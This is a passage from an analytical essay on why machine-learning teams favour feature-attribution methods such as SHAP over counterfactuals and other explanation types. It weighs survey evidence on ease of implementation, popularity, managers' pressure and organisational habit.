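Download counts wouldn't show how much availability affects which explanations teams use. A company's automated tests can download the same library hundreds of times a day, and other software may install it without anyone choosing it. A bank that keeps an internal copy might add only one download for a thousand users. A better test would compare Microsoft's customers, who have counterfactuals in their dashboard, with similar Amazon customers, whose provider offers only feature scores. If availability matters a great deal, Microsoft's customers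 should use counterfactuals much more often.

### Ease and popularity

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents why they had chosen their methods, and respondents could give several reasons. Among the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 18 (52.9%) said the method was easy to implement or had good documentation, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) said rigorous research and testing supported it. Only eight mentioned an interface that was easy for the end user.

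The survey question was about choosing a specific method within a type of explanation. The answers can help explain why someone used SHAP instead of LIME, but not why they used SHAP instead of counterfactuals. The figures also cover users of every type of explanation, including people who had used only counterfactuals or concept-based explanations. People plausibly choose between types for similar reasons, but the survey doesn't show that.

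Respondents don't seem to have agreed much on which techniques to use, despite citing popularity, since the 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques. Perhaps they meant popular in their own field, because a method that everyone uses for medical images may be unknown to people who work with tabular data.

The nine respondents who had used only readable models gave different reasons. Six cited rigorous research, five cited ease and four cited popularity. The group is tiny, but its answers suggest that ease matters less to people who have decided against post-hoc explanations.

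Only four of the 34 users of post-hoc methods had trouble finding ready-made software, while 13 had trouble fitting the method into their existing systems. The first figure could be low because people had already avoided explanation types without good software. Someone who gave up on influence functions and switched to SHAP might truthfully report no difficulty finding a tool.

Managers can strengthen a team's preference for the easiest explanation method. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and the researchers found that it sometimes became a formality. A team in that position has little reason to spend weeks defining which changes are realistic for a loan applicant. A SHAP chart satisfies the request, and the manager may have seen one before.

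Habits are also hard to change when people have no shared way of learning about alternatives. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Despite their varied tasks, they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, partly because different parts of the company lacked standard practices. A follow-up with seven practitioners found that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching. In such a company, people can use a familiar chart without having to learn a new one. The study didn't compare types of explanation, though, so it supports this account only indirectly.

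People can also treat a method's popularity as evidence of its quality. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available and widely used. If many people reason this way, each new user makes further adoption more likely, whether or not the method suits the task. This could keep feature attribution dominant for years, but it can't explain how the method first became popular.

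None of these studies asked people why they chose feature scores over another type of explanation. The most direct evidence comes from organisations that tried an alternative and described the problems they had. The insurer's influence functions were slow and returned outliers, and the Medicare project had to prevent impossible counterfactuals. The influence of engineers' working methods, tree models and colleagues' habits is inferred from how well feature scores fit them. Researchers could test this inference by asking teams which other types they considered and why they rejected them.
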